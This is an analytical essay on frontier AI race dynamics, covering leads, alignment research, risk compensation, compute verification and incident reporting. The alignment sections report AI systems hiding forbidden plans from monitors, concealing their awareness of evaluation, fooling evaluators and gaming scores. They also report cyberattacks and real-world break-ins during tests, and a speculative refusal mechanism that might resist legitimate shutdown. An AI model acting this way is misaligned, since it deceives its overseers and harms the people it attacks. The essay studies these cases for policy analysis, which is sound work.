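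The clearest pattern in that analysis was that players imitated their rivals. If the rival had just played Unsafe, a player's odds of doing the same were about 1.8 times as high (a coefficient of 0.607, p = 0.002). Each step ahead reduced the odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter (−0.296, p = 0.048), so each step behind raised them by about a third. The effect of position is fragile, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first-round choice (−0.238, p = 0.113). It also describes players after a round in which both had played Safe, whereas among players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, those further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play Unsafe again.

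Taken at face value, these numbers support only half of the case for a long lead, because the leader becomes more careful but the laggard becomes less so. If both players would otherwise play Unsafe half the time, a one-step gap lowers the leader's rate to 43% and raises the laggard's to 57%, leaving the average unchanged. The regression assumes this symmetry, so it could not have shown a net gain or loss. The experiment is also a weak test of how players behave when they face a shared disaster, because an unsafe winner in this game could harm only themselves.

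### Spending the lead, or trading it

A leader that slows down for caution loses some of the lead that allowed it to slow down, because its rival has time to catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models this with two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety work advances at a fixed speed $g$ (full racing speed is 1). Disaster becomes possible once the most capable firm gets ahead of safety. In the pacing strategy described earlier, the follower keeps racing while the leader pauses.

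Each firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate $\alpha$ and falls with its rival's at rate $\beta$. Whether the leader pauses depends mostly on how likely disaster is in a race, which a single figure called the effective hazard summarises:

- Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, the firms cannot sustain a shared slow pace, even from a tie.
- Between that figure and $(1-g)\alpha$, both racing and pacing are possible equilibria.
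- Above $(1-g)\alpha$, racing at every stage is no longer an equilibrium, while pacing still is.

With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The paper works through a case with a hazard of 0.9, in which the leader is exactly level with safety work and slightly ahead of its rival. If the rival would match the slower pace once it caught up, the leader does best to slow down. If the rival would race regardless, the leader races straight away, because that earns it 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit, 1.5% more than the 0.3396 it would earn by slowing down. Whether the leader slows down here depends on what it expects the rival to do after catching up.

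The lead can even discourage caution. In this example, the leader would be less willing to wait for a rival that was further behind, so the follower has a reason to keep racing. If safety work is far behind, which is when the danger is greatest, the leader never stops racing.

Secret progress makes restraint harder too. If each firm sees its rival's models only after a delay, one could build a lead before the other had time to respond. When the hazard is in the middle range, the firms can then keep to a shared slow pace only if the delay is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues find that public information usually raises the risk, but the teams in their model choose a safety level only once. Firms that compete repeatedly can punish each other for speeding up, but only if they can see what the other is doing.

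A leading state could trade away part of its lead instead of using it to pause. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, consider a deal in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. The deal resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear-armed states help others with civilian nuclear power in return for a promise not to build weapons. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and nine have. Stafford and Trager think this help was an important factor in some countries' decisions to forgo nuclear weapons, including Egypt's and Ukraine's, alongside other factors such as protection by nuclear-armed allies.

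Paying the laggard in cash would not work nearly as well. If the leader paid in instalments, it would stop paying once it was too far ahead to fear competition, and the laggard would expect this. If the leader paid all at once, the laggard could take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard able to re-enter the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to honour the deal. The deal can hold even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

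Whether such a deal is possible depends on the size of the gap. If the everyday benefits of AI research are small enough, the leader can persuade a laggard to stay out, provided the laggard is far enough behind. When those benefits are larger and the prize for being first is also high, the laggard must be close enough to force the leader to bargain. Stafford and Trager find that, in general, when the stakes are high, a deal requires a gap that is neither too small nor too large. A measure that entrenches the leader could therefore prevent an agreement by making the leader too secure to want one.

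### The prize for getting ahead

Protecting a lead also changes how hard companies compete to get one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that start level in a takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the top human experts in every field. Each lab devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety and chooses how much to devote to making its models more capable. A catastrophe caused by any lab destroys the value of all three.

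Gan compares how much safety labs demand before accepting one more month of delay. When a common rule binds every lab, a month of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the cumulative hazard (the total of the monthly risks) by 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab requires a cut of 8.3 points. Of this, 0.25 comes from impatience, 0.5 from the lab ignoring the harm its speed does to the others, and 7.5 from the contest, because every month of delay reduces the lab's chance of winning the commercial prize.

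| Scenario | Compute spent on capabilities | Takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, contest half as decisive | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Racing, contest twice as decisive | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The chance of catastrophe falls to 4.1% if the common rule also makes every lab put 25% of its compute into safety.

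These figures are illustrative, and the direction of the results is more believable than their size. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their compute on capabilities. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25% instead, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%. If the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest produces the assumed race.

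The rows on how decisive the contest is matter most for entrenchment. In the baseline, a lab one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize. If the contest were twice as decisive, the same lead would give it about a 75% chance. Measures that make a lead last would plausibly make the contest more decisive, since they stop rivals from winning the market back later. Every lab would then have more reason to hurry before the lead was settled. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly conclude that races between states are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of victory.

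Protection thus gives an established leader more room to be careful, but it also increases the reward for becoming the leader. The second effect is hard to dismiss because the leading company still changes often, which means companies can still compete for that reward.

One lab's restraint does little in Gan's model. If a single lab slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce their spending on capabilities only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement that the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. (A voluntary accord that several AI companies signed at the White House in September sets no limit on speed, so it would not slow this race.)

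Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are a little more hopeful about restraint in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of them work, a firm that credibly commits to a slower, safer approach should prompt its rivals to slow down too, which can leave every firm better off.

In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and having more firms shifts resources towards speed. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though each expects building the technology to do it more harm than good, because each would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway. More resources per firm always bring the technology sooner, but they can also make it safer if there are few firms. This supports reducing the number of competitors in some circumstances, which is different from extending the leader's advantage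 over those that remain.

Competition can also slow deployment. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can make firms deploy too early, but that firms may also delay to learn from their rivals' experiments. A follower with a lot to learn from the leader's mistakes might therefore be content to be behind.

Gan's most surprising result is that if every lab publishes its findings about capabilities as soon as it makes them, the labs slow down to the pace of the common rule without anyone forcing them to. No lab can have a lead, because they all work from the same frontier, so none gains on the others by going faster. Each lab's research also adds to the risk for everyone, itself included, in the same proportion as it brings forward everyone's arrival, so each lab takes the whole risk into account.

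In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, two perfectly matched teams take no precautions and disaster is certain. The labs in Gan's model are also perfectly matched, but their chance of catastrophe is about 6%, because they must publish everything and so can't win by cutting corners, as the teams in the older model can. Whether anyone can gain by speeding up may predict the danger better than the length of the lead does.

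Real publication would fall short of this ideal, as Gan acknowledges. Labs publish late and keep some work private, which restores part of the head start. Foreign rivals can also read what labs publish, and Gan leaves them out, which is a serious gap for anyone who fears that a Chinese company would use American findings to race ahead.

### What the models leave out

All of these models assume that more time can improve safety. In Gan's model, safety knowledge accumulates every month. Without that learning, racing labs would not slow down and a common rule would not require them to, because delay would only add months of exposure to dangerous systems. How much safety research can achieve in an extra six months is an empirical question, but the race models use an assumed number.

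They also assume that a leader would use the time well whenever that was in its interest. A real leader might instead spend it on extending its lead or on products. By the earlier estimate, a company six months ahead has a 15–60% chance of spending most of that time on safety. If a lead would reduce the risk by 30 percentage points when the leader used it carefully, and by nothing otherwise, that chance makes the expected reduction only about 5 to 18 points.

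The models' most important omission is what the leader wants. The model of Armstrong and colleagues counts only the teams' own interests. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* care only about profits, and Gan leaves out consumers and any harm beyond the labs' own stakes. Such models can show whether the winner avoids a disaster, but not whether the rest of the world would be glad that it won.

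To include outsiders, let $u$ be the value to them of a working AI in the leader's hands, with a disaster counting as zero. Their expected value is $s \times u$. With an enmity of 1, lengthening the lead from 0.3 to 0.5 raises the leader's safety level from 0.3 to 0.5, so outsiders gain if $u$ stays the same. But a longer lead also leaves fewer rivals able to check the leader, so $u$ may fall. If it falls by more than 40%, outsiders are worse off, even though a disaster is less likely.

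How far $u$ would fall depends on the leader. It might fall only a little for a company that stayed subject to courts, elections and its own staff. For a chief executive who plans to seize power, as in the earlier example, $u$ could be below zero if outsiders would regard the seizure as worse than the disaster. A longer lead would then do harm, because it would make the leader more careful and the leader's AI more likely to work.

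## Does alignment research help whoever leads?

Alignment research is the usual example of a safety measure that helps whoever leads. Once researchers publish a method, anyone can use it, and every leader has a reason to avoid losing control of its own systems. Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that AI systems, including Anthropic's Claude, have already directed cyberattacks at real people and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

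### Methods that work on other developers' models

Recent evidence suggests that alignment methods can work across developers. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tasked AI agents with reducing ten measurable failures in small open-weight models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks.

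Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would search the literature, propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, see its score on three to five benchmarks and try again. The rules forbade distillation from a stronger model and disqualified any method that clearly damaged general ability. The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to perfection that the method closed:

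$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

A model that went from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap. The best methods closed between 26% and 96%, depending on the failure, and all ten improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals from experienced human researchers averaged 20%. But the best human proposal did much better than the human average, and Claude beat it by only 20%, according to Anthropic's summary. The humans also had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing results.

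The starting models came from Alibaba, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Allen Institute for AI, so the methods worked on both Chinese and American systems. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic has released the software that runs the agents, and each agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees. Almost any developer could afford to run five agents for the full 48 hours, which would cost about $1,000 plus the GPUs.

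Developers have less equal access to the agents than to the results. A developer without Claude would have to run the software on another model, probably a weaker one. If AI agents take over more alignment research, the company with the best model could find new methods faster than its rivals, even if it publishes every method.

The models in the main experiments had only 2 to 7 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full alignment training. This is more encouraging, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether any of their gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. They also found that improvements from training against a single benchmark did not carry over to others.

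Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) considers most current models pretty well aligned but is very worried about future ones.

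Poor generalisation makes alignment methods less useful to every leader, without favouring any particular one. It also makes the benefit of publishing them less certain, because a method that works only in narrow contexts may also work only on models like those its inventors used.

### Safety work that speeds up AI

In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) describe four ways alignment research could also do harm, roughly in order of how much harm they expect from each. They still consider alignment work extremely valuable, and think funders can avoid most of the harm by choosing projects carefully.

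The *relative progress problem* is the challenge of making safeguards advance quickly relative to dangerous capabilities. Some alignment work advances capabilities more than safeguards. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback made GPT-4 more useful, so customers may have paid more for it, giving OpenAI more money to train its next model. More useful models can also help directly with AI research.

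Safety work can also produce ideas that improve capabilities. Researchers who increased the amount of text a language model can handle wrote that their work "would not have been possible" without inspiration from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks. Guest and colleagues doubt that such accidents matter much, since many people already look for capability improvements on purpose. They worry more about large, vaguely defined safety funds, which researchers could spend on capabilities by describing their work as alignment.

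The main proposed remedy is for governments and foundations to fund the research that reduces risk most relative to how much it increases AI systems' usefulness. Applicants would have to explain why a project reduces risk, and outside experts would look for flaws in the explanation. Possible projects include detecting deception, noticing when a system behaves in an unfamiliar way, and building deliberately misaligned models to study. Companies tend to neglect this work because it earns them little, and for the same reason it should have little effect on the leader's advantage.

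The methods of Chen and colleagues seem to carry little of this risk. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. (The ability check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points, so it would catch a collapse but not a modest loss.)

Guest and colleagues' second remedy is less neutral. If a finding would help both safety and capabilities, they suggest considering whether to share it only with people who build safeguards, perhaps through a government safety institute or the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading American companies. Companies outside the group would then get neither benefit, and the insiders' lead would grow. Guest and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy also makes a finding harder to check and build on, and say it will often be the wrong choice.

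### Systems that only look safe

An alignment method can also lead people to believe that a dangerous system is safe, which Guest and colleagues call the *false sense of security problem*. In a 2017 experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, which made the human evaluators think it had succeeded. A capable AI could do something similar on purpose, behaving well in training so that its developer would deploy it.

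A method that works on today's systems can also mislead people if it will not work on stronger ones. Microsoft's Bing chatbot became known in 2023 for bizarre and threatening replies. Microsoft could apparently have used existing techniques to make it less blatantly misaligned, but Guest and colleagues suggest that the world may have been better off because it didn't. The failure did little harm and taught many people about alignment, while a quick fix might have led people to think the problem was solved. Some companies might even do safety work mainly for appearances.

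Newer evidence makes this problem look more serious. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for translating the numbers inside a model into ordinary sentences. An audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release used this method and found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. When a model believes it is being tested, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what it writes may reveal less.

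Handing alignment research to AI agents could make false reassurance more common. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that it could produce catastrophically misleading safety cases even if the agents do not deliberately sabotage the work. Chen and colleagues avoid part of this danger by using benchmarks instead of human judgement to decide whether a method works. Their monitor still flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating. Most involved rerunning the same method to get a lucky score, but sometimes the agent tried to hide a forbidden plan from its reviewer. None of these became a reported method.

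Guest and colleagues recommend outside audits, and want researchers to say whether they expect a method to work on more capable systems. They also want developers to keep the ability to change or withdraw a system after release. A company that runs its model on its own servers can do this, but one that publishes the weights, as Moonshot does, cannot recall them. The last recommendation is therefore easier to follow for closed developers, which are currently ahead.

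### Safe enough for the developer

The *dangerous valley problem* arises because a developer bears only part of the harm from a disaster. Suppose a developer gains 10 if its system works and loses 40 in a disaster. The developer will deploy the system if the risk of disaster is below 20%. If society as a whole gains 20 from success and loses 980 in a disaster, it should accept a risk of at most 2%. Between 2% and 20%, the developer wants to deploy, but everyone else should want it not to.

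In this example, a method that cuts the risk from 30% to 10% would lower society's expected value from 0 to −80, because the developer would deploy the system at 10% but not at 30%. Cutting the risk to 1% would raise the expected value to +10. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after poor alignment results shows how a partial improvement could do harm. If a better method had brought the model just up to the company's standard, OpenAI would have deployed it, whether or not that standard was high enough for everyone else.

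This is a case of risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation* gives a simple model with a single lab, so competition plays no part. The lab chooses how far to push capabilities, $C$, after others have done an amount of safety work, $S$. Each extra unit of capability reduces the chance of survival by the same proportion, and doubling safety work halves that proportion, which makes the chance $e^{-C/S}$. If humanity survives, the lab values the result at $C + v$, where $v$ is the value it places on a world without AI. Extinction is worth 0. The lab maximises

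$$e^{-C/S}\,(C+v),$$

which gives $C = S - v$ if $S$ is larger than $v$, and no AI at all otherwise.

With $v = 1$, more safety work at first makes extinction more likely. The last column assumes that capabilities cannot go above 3, because at some point there is nothing more to gain:

| Safety work | Chance of survival, no ceiling | Chance of survival, ceiling of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
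| 2 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 47% | 47% |
| 8 | 42% | 69% |
| 30 | 38% | 90% |

Aircraft seem to have followed the pattern in the last column. Few people would have flown regularly in planes as dangerous as the Wright brothers' prototypes, so early safety improvements led to more crashes by making flying common. Later improvements made each flight much safer, because passengers gain very little from reckless flying. Racing drivers are still far from their ceiling, since going slightly faster can win a race, and they seem to offset safety improvements more than ordinary drivers do. The post takes no position on whether AI is more like aviation or motor racing.

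To address the valley, Guest and colleagues suggest making developers' incentives more like society's, through licensing or a promise to share very large profits. They also suggest limiting how many actors can deploy dangerous systems, through restrictions on computing power and strong security for model weights. Licensing, chip export controls and weight security are usually classed as measures that entrench the leader. If alignment research is reliably beneficial only with such measures in place, a funder cannot avoid the question of who leads by funding alignment.

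### Spending a safety gain on performance

Competition makes risk compensation stronger, because a company that takes more risk can also beat its rivals. Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, built an interactive model to explain a puzzle. Researchers discover a cheap way to align most AI systems and tell every company and government. Several years later, the systems that companies deploy are just as risky as before. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, explains how this could happen:

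1. Each company faces a trade-off between safety and performance. If it accepts more risk, it can build a more capable system, much as an investor who accepts more risk can expect a higher return.
2. The breakthrough makes every level of performance safer than it was.
3. Extra performance now costs less safety, and it still helps a company beat its rivals, so each company builds something more capable.
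4. The risk rises again, possibly all the way back to where it began.

An invented example shows the whole process. Companies A and B each choose a performance level $x$ from 0 to 100, and each point of performance adds $r$ to the chance that a company's system causes a disaster. A company's chance of winning is its share of the total performance, and only the winner deploys. Winning with a working system is worth 1, while losing or causing a disaster is worth 0. Company A's expected prize is

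$$\frac{x_A}{x_A+x_B}\,(1 - r x_A).$$

When both companies choose $x = 1/(3r)$, neither can do better by changing its choice. The risk of disaster, $rx$, is then one third for any $r$.

Suppose each point of performance initially adds one percentage point of risk. Companies A and B both choose a performance of 33, so the risk is 33%. Then a published method halves the risk per point. If both companies stayed at 33, the risk would fall to 17%. But if A moves to 50 while B stays at 33, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 60%, while the chance that its system works falls only from 83% to 75%. A's expected prize rises from 0.42 to 0.45, so it moves. B does the same, and both continue to raise performance until they reach 67, where the risk is 33% again.

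| Risk added per point | Performance each company chooses | Disaster risk | Disaster risk if both had stayed at 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 33 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 67 | 33% | 17% |
| 0.25 | 100 (the limit) | 25% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 100 (the limit) | 10% | 3% |

Companies already at the performance limit keep a safety gain because they can't trade it for more performance. Companies also keep part of a gain large enough to push them to the limit, as in the last two rows. Modest alignment research may therefore help most when companies care least about safety, because reckless companies are already building the most capable systems they can, while somewhat careful companies can respond to the gain by becoming less careful.

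Modeling Cooperation notes that a safety improvement can even raise total risk, but considers this highly unlikely in practice. It requires the improvement to work at every level of performance and a particular formula for who wins. The single-lab model gives more pessimistic results because the lab may initially build nothing, and better safety can lead it to start. For companies that already sell AI, losing the safety gain is probably a more realistic worry than an increase in risk, although a system that a company is holding back could still be an exception.

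The tradeoff model leaves out the possibility that new research also raises the performance limit. Modeling Cooperation expects some risk compensation in that case, but less than when companies are far from the limit.

A common rule could impose an artificial limit on performance. If regulators in the example capped performance at 33, halving the risk per point would also halve the overall risk of disaster. Alignment research combined with limits on capabilities is therefore more valuable than research alone would be under either model of risk compensation.

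*Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives a more hopeful result for steady progress, because in its model faster safety work makes it easier for two firms to slow down together. Each gives up less speed by keeping to the safe pace. In the earlier numerical example, speeding up safety work from half of racing speed to three-quarters would halve the effective hazard needed to sustain a shared slow pace, from 0.5 to 0.25. Steadily speeding up alignment research may therefore work better than a single breakthrough, since firms that hope to keep pace with safety have a reason to wait for it.

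### Keeping a method private

A private alignment method can be a competitive advantage, because its owner can build a more capable system at the same risk. If company A in the example finds the method that halves the risk per point and keeps it secret, A raises its performance to 57. B, now at a disadvantage, takes more risk and raises its performance from 33 to 38. A then wins 60% of the time.

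| What A's method does | A's chance of winning if private | Disaster risk if private | Disaster risk if published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the risk per point | 60% | 32% | 33% |
| Cuts it by nine-tenths | 71% | 19% | 10% |

In both cases, publication brings A's chance of winning back to 50%. For the smaller improvement, it has no other effect, because both companies use the gain to increase performance anyway. For the larger one, it also nearly halves the risk, because without publication B competes with the old, dangerous method and wins often enough to cause most of the disasters.

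An alignment method can help whoever leads if its owner publishes it, but the same method can lock in the current leader if that leader keeps it private. A funder who wants neutrality should make publication a condition of the grant. Publication should also be prompt, because a company that publishes a year late has had a year's advantage.

If A publishes the smaller method, it loses its whole commercial gain from the discovery. Its expected prize is 0.43 if it keeps the method secret, but only 0.33 if it publishes, which is what it was before the discovery. Companies do publish anyway, perhaps partly for reputation. Besides Anthropic's agent software, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and ready-made translators for popular open models. But companies can probably publish methods for auditing a model most easily, since these help rivals less in building a better product.

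A funder might prefer to give a method, or cheap computing power, only to the company it trusts most. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models competing developers and finds that subsidising one that is much more safety-conscious than the others can improve safety, depending on how their risks combine. However, subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious can often do harm. The events of 2026 gave little reason to expect Anthropic and OpenAI to behave very differently, so a funder choosing between them is probably in the second situation.

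### A leader with bad aims

Publication cannot fix the *bad principal problem*. If the principal wants to misuse its AI, alignment makes the misuse easier. Guest and colleagues give the example of a totalitarian government that uses aligned systems for mass surveillance or to entrench its power. Alignment makes the systems both more useful to such a government and less dangerous to use.

The value of alignment then depends on who leads. Write $u_i$ for the earlier $u$, the value of a working AI to outsiders, when leader $i$ holds it. If research raises the chance that the AI works by $\Delta s$, the benefit under that leader is

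$$D_i = \Delta s \times u_i.$$

Suppose $u$ is 100 for one possible leader and −50 for another, and research raises the chance of a working AI by 10 percentage points. The research is worth +10 if the first leads and −5 if the second does. Its expected value is positive if the first has more than a one-in-three chance of leading, but the research fails the outcome test.

Many people would consider even a tyranny better than a disaster that killed everyone, which would make $u$ positive for almost any leader. But a would-be tyrant might never use an unreliable system. Alignment would then enable a seizure of power that would not otherwise have happened. The formula leaves out this harm because it assumes that the leader deploys the system either way.

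Guest and colleagues recommend keeping powerful AI away from malicious actors by denying them licences and large amounts of computing power, protecting model weights, and limiting the release of the most powerful models. They consider malicious actors' access to other developers' models a more important danger than their building their own. In 2023, anyone with a model's weights could remove most of its safety training for a few hundred dollars. They also suggest punishing misuse and using AI to strengthen defences, such as by finding and fixing software flaws before attackers exploit them.

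These measures do little about a malicious leader that builds its own models, especially a government that issues the licences. An alternative is to change the goal of alignment. Guest and colleagues sort definitions of alignment into three groups: doing what a particular person or company wants, doing what is morally right, and avoiding catastrophic failures. A system aligned in the first sense would help its developer with a coup. It would refuse if it were trained to follow its developer except in an unlawful seizure of power, and this wouldn't require a complete theory of morality.

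A model refusing a user is very different from a model refusing its developer. An early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained only to be helpful, suggested assassinating specific AI leaders, whom it named, to a tester posing as an anti-AI radical. OpenAI then trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and Guest and colleagues note that nobody suggests OpenAI ever meant to release the early version. Those refusals did what OpenAI wanted, whereas a refusal to help OpenAI's own executives seize power would have to work even when those executives opposed it.

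If it did hold, alignment research would be much closer to leader-neutral. In the example above, suppose the second leader's AI is worth 60 to outsiders when it refuses to help with the seizure and does only ordinary work. If the refusal holds 90% of the time, $u$ rises from −50 to 49, and alignment research is worth funding whichever of the two leads. $u$ is positive as long as the refusal holds more than about 45% of the time.

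The main difficulty is that the developer decides how to train the system. A chief executive planning a coup has a strong reason to leave the refusal out or train it away later. Retraining costs little, so anyone inside the company who controls the weights can easily remove the refusal. Outside auditors could test for it before release, but they might never see a version that the company kept for itself.

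The refusal could also go wrong in two ways. A system that judges whether its principal is acting unlawfully will sometimes be mistaken, and might then resist a legitimate order to shut down or change its behaviour. The law is also a poor standard under a government that can rewrite it. If such a government led in AI, a system trained to prevent unlawful seizures of power might protect the rulers against their opponents.

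## Do verification and incident reporting help whoever leads?

Verification lets companies see what their rivals are doing, and without that they are unlikely to keep to a shared slow pace. Incident reporting deals with the failures that the rules did not prevent. Whether these measures help whoever leads, as they are usually classed as doing, depends on whom the rules bind and who sees the results.

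### Counting chips and checking training runs

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips running for months, so inspectors can count the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that a developer's declared work is what the developer claims, and that the developer has not left out any work, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one.

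Compute accounting helps inspectors detect undeclared work. Suppose two countries ban training runs larger than 5 million chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If its operator can show that 18 million went to permitted work, only 3.6 million remain, which is too few to break the rule. But several data centres can train one model together. Three centres like this one would have 10.8 million unexplained chip-hours, so inspectors have to add up the unexplained chip-hours across the whole country.

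Verification is in one respect harder on the state that leads in compute. If a country has $N$ chip-hours and the limit is $L$, the unexplained share must stay below $L/N$. That is 23% for one such data centre and 2.3% for ten. The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, so it would have to account for its chips about seven times as precisely to give the same assurance.

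Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) suggests that a verifier check declared work by re-running part of it and comparing the results. A small sample could be enough. If 5% of the entries in a log are false and a re-run exposes any false entry, checking 60 random entries has a 95% chance of catching at least one. But two honest runs of the same program can differ slightly, and those differences could hide cheating. The re-runs would also need a data centre that both governments trust not to leak their models, and nobody has built one.

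Inspectors could instead limit how chips communicate, which would not require access to the developer's code. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a chip that answers users sends out little more than text. Inspectors could let chips communicate freely within groups of 128 but restrict each group's connection to the outside. A group could still serve users but would be nearly useless in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology.

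Inspectors could find hidden chips more easily by tracking chips from the factory than by searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips. They could record new chips as they leave the production line, then count them in data centres and install cameras to make sure they stay there. A chip could also show roughly where it is by replying quickly to servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else.

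### People as a check

Staff who know about a violation can report it, and inspectors can interview them. This needs no new technology, but Baker and colleagues note that its success depends on how many accomplices a cheat needs and how loyal they are. Suppose each person who knows about a secret training run has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does is 87% if 200 people know and 18% if 20 people know. If AI agents take over more of the work in AI labs, fewer people will know what a lab is doing, and this check will weaken.

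Whistleblowing may work better in some countries than in others. An engineer in California who reports a violation has legal protection and a free press, while an engineer whose government ordered the violation may have neither. A treaty that relied mainly on whistleblowers would therefore expose cheating by a democracy more often than by an autocracy. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to protect whistleblowers from their own governments, but inspectors and chip records seem to depend less on the political system.

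Intelligence agencies can watch a rival without its consent, but their evidence is a poor basis for settling a dispute because they can't easily show it to anyone else.

| Method | Usable now? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors counting chips | Yes, if states admit them | Needs physical access |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Yes | Depends on staff loyalty |
| Intelligence gathering | Yes | Evidence is hard to share |
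| Security features in chips | Partly | States may not trust the supplier |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | No | Need design and testing by both sides |
| Power meters combined with re-runs | No | Need a data centre that both sides trust |

The methods that inspectors could use today are the most intrusive or the least certain. Scher and Thiergart are still hopeful, because greater access can often make up for missing technology. In November 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test one tamper-proof monitoring device for existing chips in less than two years. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed such devices as needing substantial research.

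Verification also interacts with measures usually thought to lock in the leader. Scher and Thiergart note that export controls make verification easier, because fewer governments have large numbers of chips and so fewer need to take part. Strong weight security also helps, because inspectors can monitor a model only if it stays in the data centre they are watching. But Baker and colleagues argue that checking how buyers use exported chips could replace some blanket export bans.

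### What companies have to report

Three laws set the main reporting duties for frontier developers. CGTN (2026) noted that the European Union's duty covers only the most powerful models and contrasted it with Washington's voluntary approach.

| Law | Who receives reports | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
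| New York's RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay (2 to 15 days under a voluntary code of practice) | Duties since August 2025, with powers to fine since August 2026 |

The fines in the American laws are small. California's go up to $1 million per violation, while OpenAI was seeking funding in September at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Congress could also replace the state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill, which would have overridden so much state law that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

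The definition of an incident matters as much as the reporting deadline. California's SB 53 covers deaths or injuries from stolen weights or from a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer outside a test in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of hacking ability. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. These cases probably fall outside the law's definition, because they happened inside tests and Anthropic reported no injuries.

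They also show a weakness in any deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with the evaluator METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A 15-day deadline would not have shortened the seven months before anyone noticed the January incident.

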